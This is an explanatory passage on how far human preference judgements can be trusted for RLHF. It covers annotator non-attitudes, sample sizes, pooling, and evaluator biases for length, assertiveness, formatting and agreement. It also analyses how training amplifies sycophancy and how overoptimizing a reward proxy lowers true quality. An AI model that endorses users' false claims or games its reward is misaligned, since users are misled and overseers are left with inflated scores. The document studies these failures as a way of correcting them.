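Researchers can ask the same person again to find out whether a disagreement reflects a stable difference between people. Sometimes the person turns out to have had no view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several political issues, people who answered the same survey question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Many had apparently replied to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that annotators often do the same, and that developers train models on these answers as if they expressed human values.

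They sort annotators' answers into four types. Their examples come from PRISM, Kirk and colleagues' 2024 dataset of AI conversations rated on a 100-point scale. In each example, one person scored the same reply more than once.

| Type of answer | What lies behind it | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 10, 50 and 100 for a routine reply to "Hello" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
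| Constructed preference | A view that the person forms on the spot, from whatever seems relevant at the time | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | A failure of the task, such as confusion over what to judge | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen annotators |
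| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a firm one | 63 and 85 for a reply that agreed with a political opinion | Use it for training |

Someone with a genuine preference should give similar answers at a later date, when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and when the outputs appear in a different order. Their answers to different questions about the same value should also be consistent with each other. But two people can pass all four tests even if one always reads "helpful" as "informative" and the other always reads it as "comforting". Detecting this difference in interpretation requires interviews or a statistical comparison of how different groups use the word.

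Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant had scored identical content at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as genuine. The 57% classified as non-attitudes is a share of cases already selected for inconsistency, not of all ratings. The classification depended partly on the subject. For example, an unstable score for a greeting counted as a non-attitude because the researchers saw no plausible basis for a preference about it.

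PluriHarms is a dataset in which people rate how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. In a test of how wording affects these ratings, people scored three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. A person's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

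The researchers next tested whether inconsistency affects decisions. For each annotator, they measured how much scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, and divided this by the variation in random sets of that person's scores. They then drew panels of five annotators and took the majority verdict on whether each prompt was harmful. Removing the more inconsistent annotators flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent half also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. If inconsistent people tend to be more lenient, adding more of them will not cancel out their errors.

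The 18.6% should be treated with caution, because the measure may count careful annotators as inconsistent. Someone who separates mild prompts from severe ones within a theme will also have widely varying scores. An appendix to the study reports 17 flipped prompts when only the consistent half voted and 11 when only the inconsistent half did, but doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Keeping only the less consistent annotators also changed verdicts, so some of the flips may come from asking a different small panel. The researchers did not test whether a reward model learns better from the filtered data, which they call an open question.

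They also concede that people probably have stable preferences when one output is clearly better than another, and that many RLHF judgements are of this kind. The higher agreement on easy summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' work is consistent with this. But a stable preference can still be wrong. For example, the reviewer who missed the hidden row in the spreadsheet might choose the workbook with the chart every time.

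### When ratings and comparisons conflict

People's answers can also change with the form of the question. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings from 1 to 7 for individual outputs and, separately, pairwise comparisons of the same outputs. They expected an output rated 5 to beat one rated 4. Across 500 human comparisons, the ratings and the comparisons matched only 40.6% of the time.

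Most of the mismatches were mild. In 45% of cases, one method produced a tie and the other a winner, which is unsurprising when a seven-point scale forces outputs of slightly different quality into the same score. The two methods picked opposite winners in 14.2% of cases. That figure may overstate the effect of the question's form, because people also disagree when they answer the same form of question. When Bansal and colleagues checked one person's comparisons against the majority of three others, agreement was 62.7%, with half credit when only one side called a tie.

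The choice of method still affected which training approach appeared to work. The researchers trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using feedback from GPT-3.5 because human feedback was too expensive at that scale. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 outputs from the same language model, and people judged the picks against a stronger model's outputs.

When evaluators compared outputs directly, the reward model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings improved it by 5.3. When evaluators rated outputs instead, the model trained on comparisons lost its advantage, with an improvement of 4.3 points against 5 for the one trained on ratings. A developer may therefore see a larger improvement if it trains and tests with the same form of question than if it uses different ones.

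### How many judgements are enough?

Even with stable evaluators, a developer can mistake chance for a difference between two models. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) calculates how many judgements are needed to avoid this. The number depends on the preference margin, δ, which is the distance between 50% and the share of evaluators who prefer one model. If 56% prefer the new model, δ is 0.06.

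Suppose evaluators have no overall preference. In *n* independent judgements, the share choosing the new model will still vary around 50%, with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√*n*. The usual test reports a difference when the observed share is at least 1.96 standard deviations from 50%, so that it raises a false alarm only 5% of the time. For the test to detect a real difference 90% of the time, the true share has to lie another 1.28 standard deviations out, or 3.24 in total. Setting δ equal to 3.24 × 0.5/√*n* and solving for *n* gives:

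*n* ≈ 2.63 / δ²

| True share who prefer the new model | δ | Judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 731 |
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,052 |
| 52% | 0.02 | 6,575 |
| 51% | 0.01 | 26,300 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgements. These counts exclude ties, so a study with many ties needs more judgements. Each comparison in GDPval took an expert an hour or more. At one hour each, confirming a 56% win rate would take 731 hours.

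Lee applied the formula to votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public site where users compare models without knowing which is which. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, 6 (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less. The median margin among those six was 0.072, for which the formula gives about 506 votes. Lee describes 500 or fewer as typical for Arena. With only 34 pairs, the 17.6% is a rough estimate. The share also varies with the type of output, at 14.2% in a dataset of image comparisons and 41% in one of code comparisons.

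Finding no significant difference between two models does not show that they are equal. If 56% of people really prefer the new model, a test with 200 judgements will miss the difference about 60% of the time. If the 200 judgements split evenly, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 43% to 57%, so either model could still have a modest lead. To claim that the models are practically equal, a developer would have to decide what difference is too small to matter, then collect enough judgements to rule out anything larger.

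Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements to estimate the margin before committing to a full study. A pilot this size can show that a difference is large, but it can't reliably determine exactly how many judgements the full study needs. If 56% of 50 people prefer the new model, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. The formula would give 66 judgements if the true share were 70%, and far more than 731 if it were close to 50%.

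Changing the prompts can help more than collecting extra votes. For the same pairs of models, the variance in preferences between prompts was about 1.5 times as high on Arena, where users write their own prompts, as on MT-Bench, a fixed set of test prompts. Fixed prompts make some differences easier to detect, but they measure preferences on a narrower range of requests. Lee also proves that choosing how to divide a budget among types of prompt cannot help much when the difference between two models is small and spread across all the types.

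The formula assumes that judgements are independent. Lee found almost no correlation between Arena votes on the same prompt, but a company that asks the same few reviewers to make hundreds of comparisons has less reason to expect independence. Even a tiny correlation matters when the margin is small. At δ = 0.05, a correlation of 0.001 among all the judgements raises the number needed from about 1,050 to more than 10,000. If evaluators share a bias, collecting more judgements doesn't remove it and only makes the developer more confident in the biased result.

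### What one score does when people differ

So far the aim has been to estimate the average preference accurately. But when groups want different things, the average may not match what any group wants, and the result depends on how the developer combines their answers.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study preference data that leave out something that affects people's choices, such as who they are or what they want the output for. They show that standard reward learning on such data behaves like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how well it does against all the others.

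For example, the spreadsheet start-up could answer a question about market size with a single figure, a one-page summary or a full workbook. Suppose 60% of its evaluators are in a hurry and rank them in that order. The other 40% want to check the reasoning, so they put the summary first, the workbook second and the bare figure last. If the start-up collects equally many comparisons of each pair, the results are:

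| Output | Wins against figure | Wins against summary | Wins against workbook | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | – | 60% | 60% | 120 |
| Summary | 40% | – | 100% | 140 |
| Workbook | 40% | 0% | – | 40 |

A majority prefers the figure to each alternative, but the summary has the most wins overall. The Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when each output's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so an output with more wins must get a higher score. Here the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for the summary, 1.24 for the figure and 0 for the workbook. These scores imply that 58% of people would choose the summary over the figure, but only 40% do.

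The summary may be a sensible compromise, since everybody ranks it first or second, but the figure would have scored higher than the summary if the start-up had left the workbook out of its comparisons. A reward model's ranking of two outputs can therefore depend on whether the developer also tested a third that no evaluator ranks first. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each output. This would at least show the developer which outputs divide people.

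Reinforcement learning with a weak penalty can then remove almost all of the lower-scoring outputs, as with the plain workbook, even if a large minority prefers them. To learn whose preferences have disappeared, a developer needs to know who gave each answer. PRISM records participants' backgrounds with their ratings and covers 1,500 people from 75 countries. Kirk and colleagues found in this data that preferences vary with the person and the context, which pooled anonymous votes would hide. But Ghafouri and colleagues found three different scores in PRISM for a reply to "Hello", so not every difference between its participants is a difference in values.

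In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for overlooked preferences within one country. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge three AI answers to each of 107 prompts about local issues. Three people judged each prompt's answers and could accept as many as they liked. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers each had majority approval, so picking a single winner would discard an answer that most of the panel found acceptable. For example, someone might accept 1957 or 1963 as the year Malaysia became independent, because Malaya gained independence in 1957 and joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963.

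The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted about 65% of the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one majority-accepted answer. Participants' written reasons are better evidence that they were not answering at random. For example, some valued an answer about the use of Malay at work because it explained the tension between national identity and office practice, although a more pragmatic answer had won.

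Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, and a reward model does not have to eliminate every runner-up. Two equally popular answers get equal scores, so the scores don't push training towards either. The study's more lasting point is that when evaluators must pick a winner, the data don't show whether they find both answers acceptable or find the rejected one offensive.

### The case for a single pooled score

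A pooled score still predicts group preferences well in many settings. Despite the 63% agreement rate, Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons was very well calibrated. When it gave an output a 70% chance of being preferred, workers chose that output about 70% of the time. The model was slightly underconfident when they trained it on harmlessness comparisons as well, and its scores became less reliable as training pushed them higher. Within the range they tested, though, the scores accurately estimated how often the pool of workers would prefer an output, which is what scores in a Bradley–Terry model are meant to do.

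Scoring groups separately also requires much more data. Testing for a 56% preference in each of ten groups takes 731 judgements per group, or 7,310 in total, and some groups may have too few evaluators. Fitting a model to each individual is even harder if that person's answers change from week to week. A developer with one default assistant still has to choose a compromise between groups, even if it models each one separately.

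Pooling evaluators' judgements is easiest to defend when most people want the same thing and disagree mainly by mistake, as they probably do about whether a summary is faithful to its source. It is harder to defend when the same people are outvoted every time. A 60% to 40% split produces the same score whether the 40% are different people on each question or always one community, so a developer can tell these cases apart only if it records which evaluator made each choice.

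## What do evaluators reward besides correctness and usefulness?

Recording who made each choice helps a developer see where groups of evaluators differ, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the groups make. Collecting more judgements averages out random errors, such as a misread line or a wrong click, but not a bias that most evaluators share.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows why this matters. Let *q* be the score gap between outputs A and B if evaluators checked everything, and let *b* be a bonus for some visible feature that only A has, such as a chart:

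P(A beats B) = σ(*q* + *b*)

Suppose the start-up's charted workbook is slightly worse than a plain one, with *q* = −0.2, so that thorough reviewers would choose it 45% of the time. If the chart adds a bonus of 0.4, hurried reviewers choose it 55% of the time. With 11 hurried reviewers, the charted workbook has a 63% chance of winning the majority. Increasing the number of reviewers to 1,001 raises the chance of this wrong result to 99.9%.

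### Assertive wording

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides factual errors. They had five language models write a total of 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Some prompts included a hidden instruction to sound authoritative, or to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic. Others asked for simple or complex language. Crowd workers marked the errors in each output, and the researchers themselves checked 300 outputs for each type of error to estimate the true rates.

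| Style of output | Factual errors, crowd workers | Factual errors, researchers | Crowd rate as a share of researchers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Of the three styles, crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, while the researchers found the most there. Anyone who relied on the crowd workers would have judged the assertive style the most accurate.

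The researchers' rates are rough, because they knew what they were testing and had only 300 outputs, about 60 for each of the five styles. Cautious outputs also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The figures exclude refusals, which rose from 3.5% of outputs to 24% under the cautious instruction. But the gap between the crowd workers and the researchers is too large for these problems to explain easily.

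Assertive outputs also received higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. The tone may not have caused the higher scores, because good answers may sound more confident. In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues asked one group to score quality from 1 to 5 and another to mark ten kinds of error in the same outputs. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a developer may learn little about accuracy from a single overall score.

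Asking about each quality separately only partly solves this. The researchers included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowd workers rightly marked these down as irrelevant, but they also rated them as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt. A bad first impression had apparently affected their ratings on unrelated criteria.

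### Length

A simple measure of the preference for length is how often the longer of two answers wins. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) reported this in *A Long Way to Go*. In WebGPT, an OpenAI dataset in which people compared long answers to general questions, the longer answer won 55.7% of the time. On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, the longer of two technical answers had more upvotes 59.6% of the time.

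Recent data show a similar preference for longer answers in English and a much stronger one in some other languages. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of how well language models judge answers in seven languages, human annotators preferred the longer answer in 60.2% of comparisons on average, with 53.9% in English, 52.7% in Norwegian and 77.0% in Hindi. The rate ranged from 51.0% to 67.8% depending on which criterion the annotators were applying. The English figure is slightly lower than WebGPT's, but the tasks differ too much to conclude that the bias has shrunk.

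These figures do not prove that evaluators reward length for its own sake, because longer answers may be more informative, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. The Hindi result could mean that the annotators liked long answers, or that the short answers in Hindi were more often incomplete. Hosking and colleagues found that people preferred longer outputs only until the text began to repeat itself, which suggests that they wanted content as well as length.

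Replacing people with an LLM judge (a language model that scores or compares outputs) doesn't remove the preference for longer answers. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time, more often than people did. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers, GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice in 419 test cases. In 248 of them, it chose a long answer over a concise one that people preferred.

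### Agreement with the user

Evaluators may also favour an answer because it agrees with what the user already believes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's 2022 data on helpfulness. They had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. They then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices:

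P(A beats B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the strength of that feature's effect. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, although an authoritative tone sometimes had a larger one. Truthfulness also helped. Effects of this size add up. Under the formula, a reply with four features that each raise its chance of winning from 50% to 56% would win about 72% of the time against an otherwise equal reply.

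This analysis leaves out whether the user was right. If a user correctly believes that a bill contains a mistake, a good answer should agree. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta therefore used a language model to judge both how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They applied this to three datasets: the Anthropic data, votes from Arena, and Community Alignment, in which annotators from five countries chose among four replies.

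The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply agreed with the user more than the other reply did, minus the share in which it agreed less. In the remaining comparisons, both replies agreed with the user equally.

| Dataset | Preferred reply agreed more | Preferred reply agreed less | Gap | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
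|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn flattery from annotators who generally like agreement. This conclusion fits the Anthropic and Community Alignment figures reasonably well, since the preference for agreement is stronger where agreement is appropriate. It fits the Arena figures less well, because voters favoured the more agreeable reply by a wider margin when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, such as an unfair account of a quarrel, than when they stated valid facts.

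The low figures for Community Alignment show that a strong preference for agreement is not inevitable. They are not evidence that the bias is disappearing, because the dataset's annotators, prompts and instructions all differ from the other two datasets'. The Meta team suggests that the evaluator's role matters, because an Arena voter may pick the reply they personally like, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more about which values the reply expresses.

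Evaluators can also choose a wrong answer because it persuades them, even if they don't want it to agree with them. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, a model wrote one paragraph correcting the belief and 4,096 arguing for it. A reward model chose the best of the 4,096, and five crowd workers, who were not allowed to look anything up, compared it with the correction.

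The workers usually preferred the correction, but did so less often when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The test was deliberately severe because it used the best of thousands of attempts to deceive, and few ordinary answers are selected that way. It is still relevant to training, which also selects for whatever scores well. The workers were judging replies to somebody else, so a wish to hear their own opinions confirmed can't explain their mistakes.

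### Fluency and formatting

Grammar and spelling no longer separate good outputs from bad ones. Hosking and colleagues found such errors in about 1% of outputs or fewer, even with models from 2023. They cite a study by Kabir and colleagues of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions. In that study, 52% of the answers contained errors, but people still preferred them to human answers 39% of the time. Kabir and colleagues attribute this partly to the chatty, detailed style.

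Formatting has a clearer effect in ordinary preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection that developers often use to train reward models. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. As with length, the structured answers may also have been better in other ways.

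Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature (length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. People judged 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgements per pair. On average, they liked answers slightly less when the answers had more of a feature, with a correlation of −0.12. Reward models tended to score those answers higher, with a correlation of +0.36.

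People chose the flattering version only about half the time, but the flattery was blunt. One example began by telling the user they were "absolutely right to ask about exercise". Evaluators may recognise such obvious flattery and still favour a reply that accepts a user's mistaken assumption without correcting it. Evaluators may also react differently from users who are flattered themselves.

Lists were an exception to the general pattern. Reward models strongly favoured them and agreed with the human majority on about 85% of those pairs, which implies that people usually preferred the list too. Adding formatting alone may matter less. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two annotators compared 30 pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bold text. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while four of five LLM judges chose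 it between 73% and 97% of the time. With only 60 human judgements, the true figure for people could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 69%, so the result doesn't show whether people prefer either version.

### Why evaluators use shortcuts

Annotators can see an output's tone, length and layout immediately, but they need time to check its facts. Hosking and colleagues argue that annotators look for ways to make the task easier, so they rely on features they can judge quickly. The paper's agreement figures fit this explanation. On a scale that corrects for chance, agreement between annotators was 0.94 on whether an output was a refusal, which is obvious at once, but only 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error.

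When evaluators are paid per task, careful checking can lower their hourly pay. The crowd workers in that study received £0.60 for checking two outputs for errors and were instructed to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. Median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. A worker who spent ten minutes per pair looking up facts would have earned £3.60 an hour.

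In the same study, people who had just checked an output for specific faults gave overall scores that matched those faults more closely than other people's scores did. This suggests that evaluators care about errors when they notice them. But the checklist may also have told them what to care about, and the researchers did not vary how much time people had. The time and effort needed for checking is a plausible common cause of these biases, but a direct test would have to vary it and measure whether the biases change too.

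Using a shortcut is often reasonable. Suppose 80% of an analyst's memos are correct. She writes assertively in 60% of the correct ones but in only 30% of the wrong ones, because she hedges when she is unsure. An assertive memo is then correct 89% of the time and a cautious one 70%. A reader with no time to check should trust the assertive memos more.

The shortcut fails when the writer can produce the visible feature without doing the work that usually accompanies it. If the analyst learns to sound equally sure of everything, her assertive memos are correct only 80% of the time, and the reader can learn nothing from her tone. A language model can be in this position from the start, since it can write an authoritative paragraph just as easily whether it is right or wrong about the subject. In the outputs that Hosking and colleagues checked, the assertive ones contained about twice as many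 factual errors as the cautious ones, so assertiveness was a sign of lower accuracy.

Evaluators can also overlook a shortcut that would help them judge accuracy. In the same experiment, the researchers found factual errors in 18.6% of outputs written in complex language and 25.0% of those in simple language, so complexity was a slightly useful sign of accuracy. But the crowd workers reported errors at almost the same rate for both styles, 4.4% and 5.1%.

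### When style is part of quality

Style can add value, so it may be wrong to call these preferences biases. A clear list of steps is easier to follow while cooking than a paragraph, and a well-chosen chart can show in seconds a pattern that is hard to see in a table. If two answers are equally accurate, the one a reader can understand and use more quickly is better.

Whether a preference for such features counts as an error depends on what the developer uses the judgements for. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that length, confidence and emojis can influence votes even when the information is of similar quality. It adds that this influence is hard to separate from genuine preference and doesn't make the votes worthless.

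Arena statistically corrects its results for the effect of style, but any such correction risks removing the real benefits of a clear layout along with the undeserved ones. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test from Arena votes in which people rejected the longer or more heavily formatted answer. This test can show whether a reward model agrees with these voters, but not whether they chose the more accurate answer.

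Experiments that change the style and hold the content fixed come closer, but they still don't show whether the style helps readers. *Judging the Judges* treats its 57% result as confirmation that formatting gives no real advantage in readability. That goes too far, because the sample is small and because people may fail to notice that a layout helps them, or may like one that slows them down. To find out whether formatting helps, researchers would have to give each version to different readers and measure how quickly and accurately they use it.

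The start-up could run such a test on its two workbooks. It could correct the total in the charted one, so that the two differ only in presentation, and ask customers to find the market size, identify the largest group of clinics and decide how many people to hire. If customers with the chart do better, the chart helps. The start-up could then restore the £32 million error and ask reviewers to choose between the workbooks after ten minutes, and again after someone shows them the hidden row. Reviewers who switch to the plain workbook had been relying on the chart as a sign that the numbers were right. Those who still choose the charted one presumably value the chart enough to fix the formula themselves.

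## What does a model learn when it is trained on evaluators' approval?

Hurried reviewers chose the workbook with the chart only 55% of the time, but training on their choices with a weak enough penalty can produce an assistant that adds a chart to nearly every workbook.

### From a slight lean to a habit

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out the mathematics for one behaviour, endorsing a user's false claim. They start from the ideal solution to the RLHF objective, which multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward *r*. This factor is e^(β*r*), where β is the strength of the optimisation. Their β is the reciprocal of the penalty weight called β earlier, so β = 10 here corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.1.

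When β is small, the behaviour changes by approximately:

change in share ≈ β × Cov(*A*, *r*)

*A* is 1 if an output endorses the false claim and 0 if it corrects it, and *r* is the output's reward. The covariance, Cov, measures whether the two go together among the outputs of the starting model. It is positive if endorsements tend to earn more reward than corrections, and in that case training produces more endorsements. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance has a simple form:

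Cov(*A*, *r*) = *p*(1 − *p*) × (average reward for endorsing − average reward for correcting)

Here *p* is the share of outputs that endorse the claim before training.

Suppose a customer writes that the market for veterinary software is worth £32 million and asks the spreadsheet assistant to confirm it. The starting model does so in 40% of samples. An endorsement earns a reward of 1.0 and a correction earns 0.5. The covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12, so with β = 2 the share rises by about 0.24, from 40% to 64%. The exact solution gives nearly the same answer:

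0.4e² / (0.4e² + 0.6e¹) ≈ 64.4%

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.5 means that about 62% of evaluators would choose the endorsement over the correction. The table gives the exact results for this gap and for a gap of 0.2, which corresponds to a 55% preference.

| Strength of optimisation, β | Outputs that endorse the claim, if 55% of evaluators prefer endorsement | Outputs that endorse the claim, if 62% prefer it |
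|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 45% | 52% |
| 2 | 50% | 64% |
| 4 | 60% | 83% |
| 10 | 83% | 99% |

The approximation fails when optimisation is strong. With the larger gap and β = 10, it gives an impossible share of 160%. But it still shows which way the behaviour moves and why the starting model matters. The term *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the model is evenly split and close to zero when it almost always does the same thing. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that is confident of the facts, whatever the user believes, is largely safe from the effect. That holds only for weak optimisation. If the assistant endorses the £32 million figure in only 1% of samples and the reward gap is 0.5, β = 2 raises the share to 2.7%, but β = 10 raises it to 60%.

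### How evaluators' choices produce the gap

The reward gap comes from comparisons in which one reply endorses the false claim and the other corrects it. Endorsements don't always earn more reward when people choose them more than half the time, because the reward model turns each winning percentage into a score gap, and a heavy defeat produces a much larger gap than a narrow win.

For example, suppose 90% of the endorsing replies are tactful, and evaluators prefer each of these to a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% are so fawning that evaluators prefer them only 1% of the time. Evaluators then choose the endorsement in about 54% of comparisons. But the average endorsement scores slightly lower than a correction, because the tactful replies score only 0.41 above a correction while the fawning ones score 4.6 below it.

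Very weak optimisation would make endorsements a little rarer in this case. Stronger optimisation would make them more common, because it soon eliminates the fawning replies and then increases the share of tactful ones. With β = 2, endorsements would rise from 40% to about 57% of outputs. A developer who checked only the average reward would therefore miss the problem. The training would also have removed the endorsements that evaluators most easily recognise as flattery.

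Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why evaluators might favour replies that endorse a user's mistaken belief. Agreement may seem kinder, even to an evaluator who doesn't share the belief, or the evaluator may share it. They conjecture that if evaluators often share the user's belief, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, but they don't test this. It would fit Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that Arena voters, who judge replies to their own prompts, favoured agreement with invalid moral claims more than other evaluators did. But those datasets differed in many other ways.

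### Does the reward predict the change?

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour endorsement. They took factual questions with known answers and added pressure from the user. Some prompts included a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In others, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with between about 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies.

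The supportive replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models, so the larger ones were no better in this respect.

The researchers then used best-of-*n*, in which a language model writes *n* replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger *n* means stronger optimisation. As *n* grew, the selected replies became more sycophantic on the prompts where supportive replies had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. The same language model was also more sycophantic overall with PPO training than without it.

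The result confirms that the reward gap predicts the direction of the change, but it is weaker evidence that evaluators' preference for agreement caused the gap. The two sets of replies came from different instructions, so they may also have differed in length, warmth or confidence, and the researchers did not control for this. Part of the gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging tone. The cause of the gap matters to a developer deciding what to change in the data.

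### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. The developer subtracts an amount λ from the reward whenever an output endorses a false claim, and chooses λ so that training leaves the rate of endorsement where it started:

λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(*m*₁ / *m*₀))

Here *m*₁ is the average of e^(β*r*) over the endorsing outputs and *m*₀ is its average over the correcting ones. In the £32 million example these are e² and e¹, so λ is 0.5. This lowers the reward for an endorsement to 0.5, the same as for a correction, so the share stays at 40%. If corrections already do better under the optimisation, λ is zero and the rewards don't change.

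The penalty stops sycophancy from rising while changing the result of ordinary training as little as possible. The researchers proved this mathematically for an ideal model but did not train a model with the penalty. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-*n* sampling.

The penalty is hard to apply in practice because the developer must detect endorsement reliably and know that the user's claim is false. Endorsement can be as subtle as leaving out an inconvenient fact, and training may produce forms of it that the detector misses. If the penalty also applied to true claims, the assistant would learn to argue with customers whose sums were right. The penalty is also only guaranteed to prevent an increase in endorsement of false claims, so an assistant that endorsed them 40% of the time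 before training would still do so afterwards.

### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model can be wrong in ways other than a bias towards agreement. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how overall quality changes as a model optimises against a reward with many kinds of error. Asking people for new judgements at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a model in place of human judges.

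"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold standard", treating its scores as the true quality of an output. This gold model compared 100,000 pairs of outputs and always chose the one it scored higher. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the language model's outputs with the gold model.

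The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, this formula described the gold score well:

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here *d* is the distance from the starting model, measured as the square root of the KL divergence, and log is the natural logarithm. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve, and this β is different from the one used above for the strength of optimisation. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at the start, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors undo the improvement.

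Some calculus shows that the gold score peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero, its starting value, when *d* is e (about 2.72) times as large. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve looks like this:

| Distance *d* | Gold score *R*(*d*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 (the peak) |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.51 |

A developer who saw only the proxy score would have no reason to stop at 2.7.

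For best-of-*n*, the formula is *R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*). Gao and colleagues proposed it after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than if they had chosen it to fit results they already had.

The researchers attribute the fall in quality mainly to outputs unlike any the proxy learned from. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, so the proxy gives a higher score to an answer far longer than anyone would want. Random noise in the proxy is another source of error, but it need not lower quality. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both vary equally and follow a bell curve, then selecting for a high proxy score still improves quality, though only half of the gain in the score is real and the rest is luck.

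Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the final gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than guessing. A language model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion, so it gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

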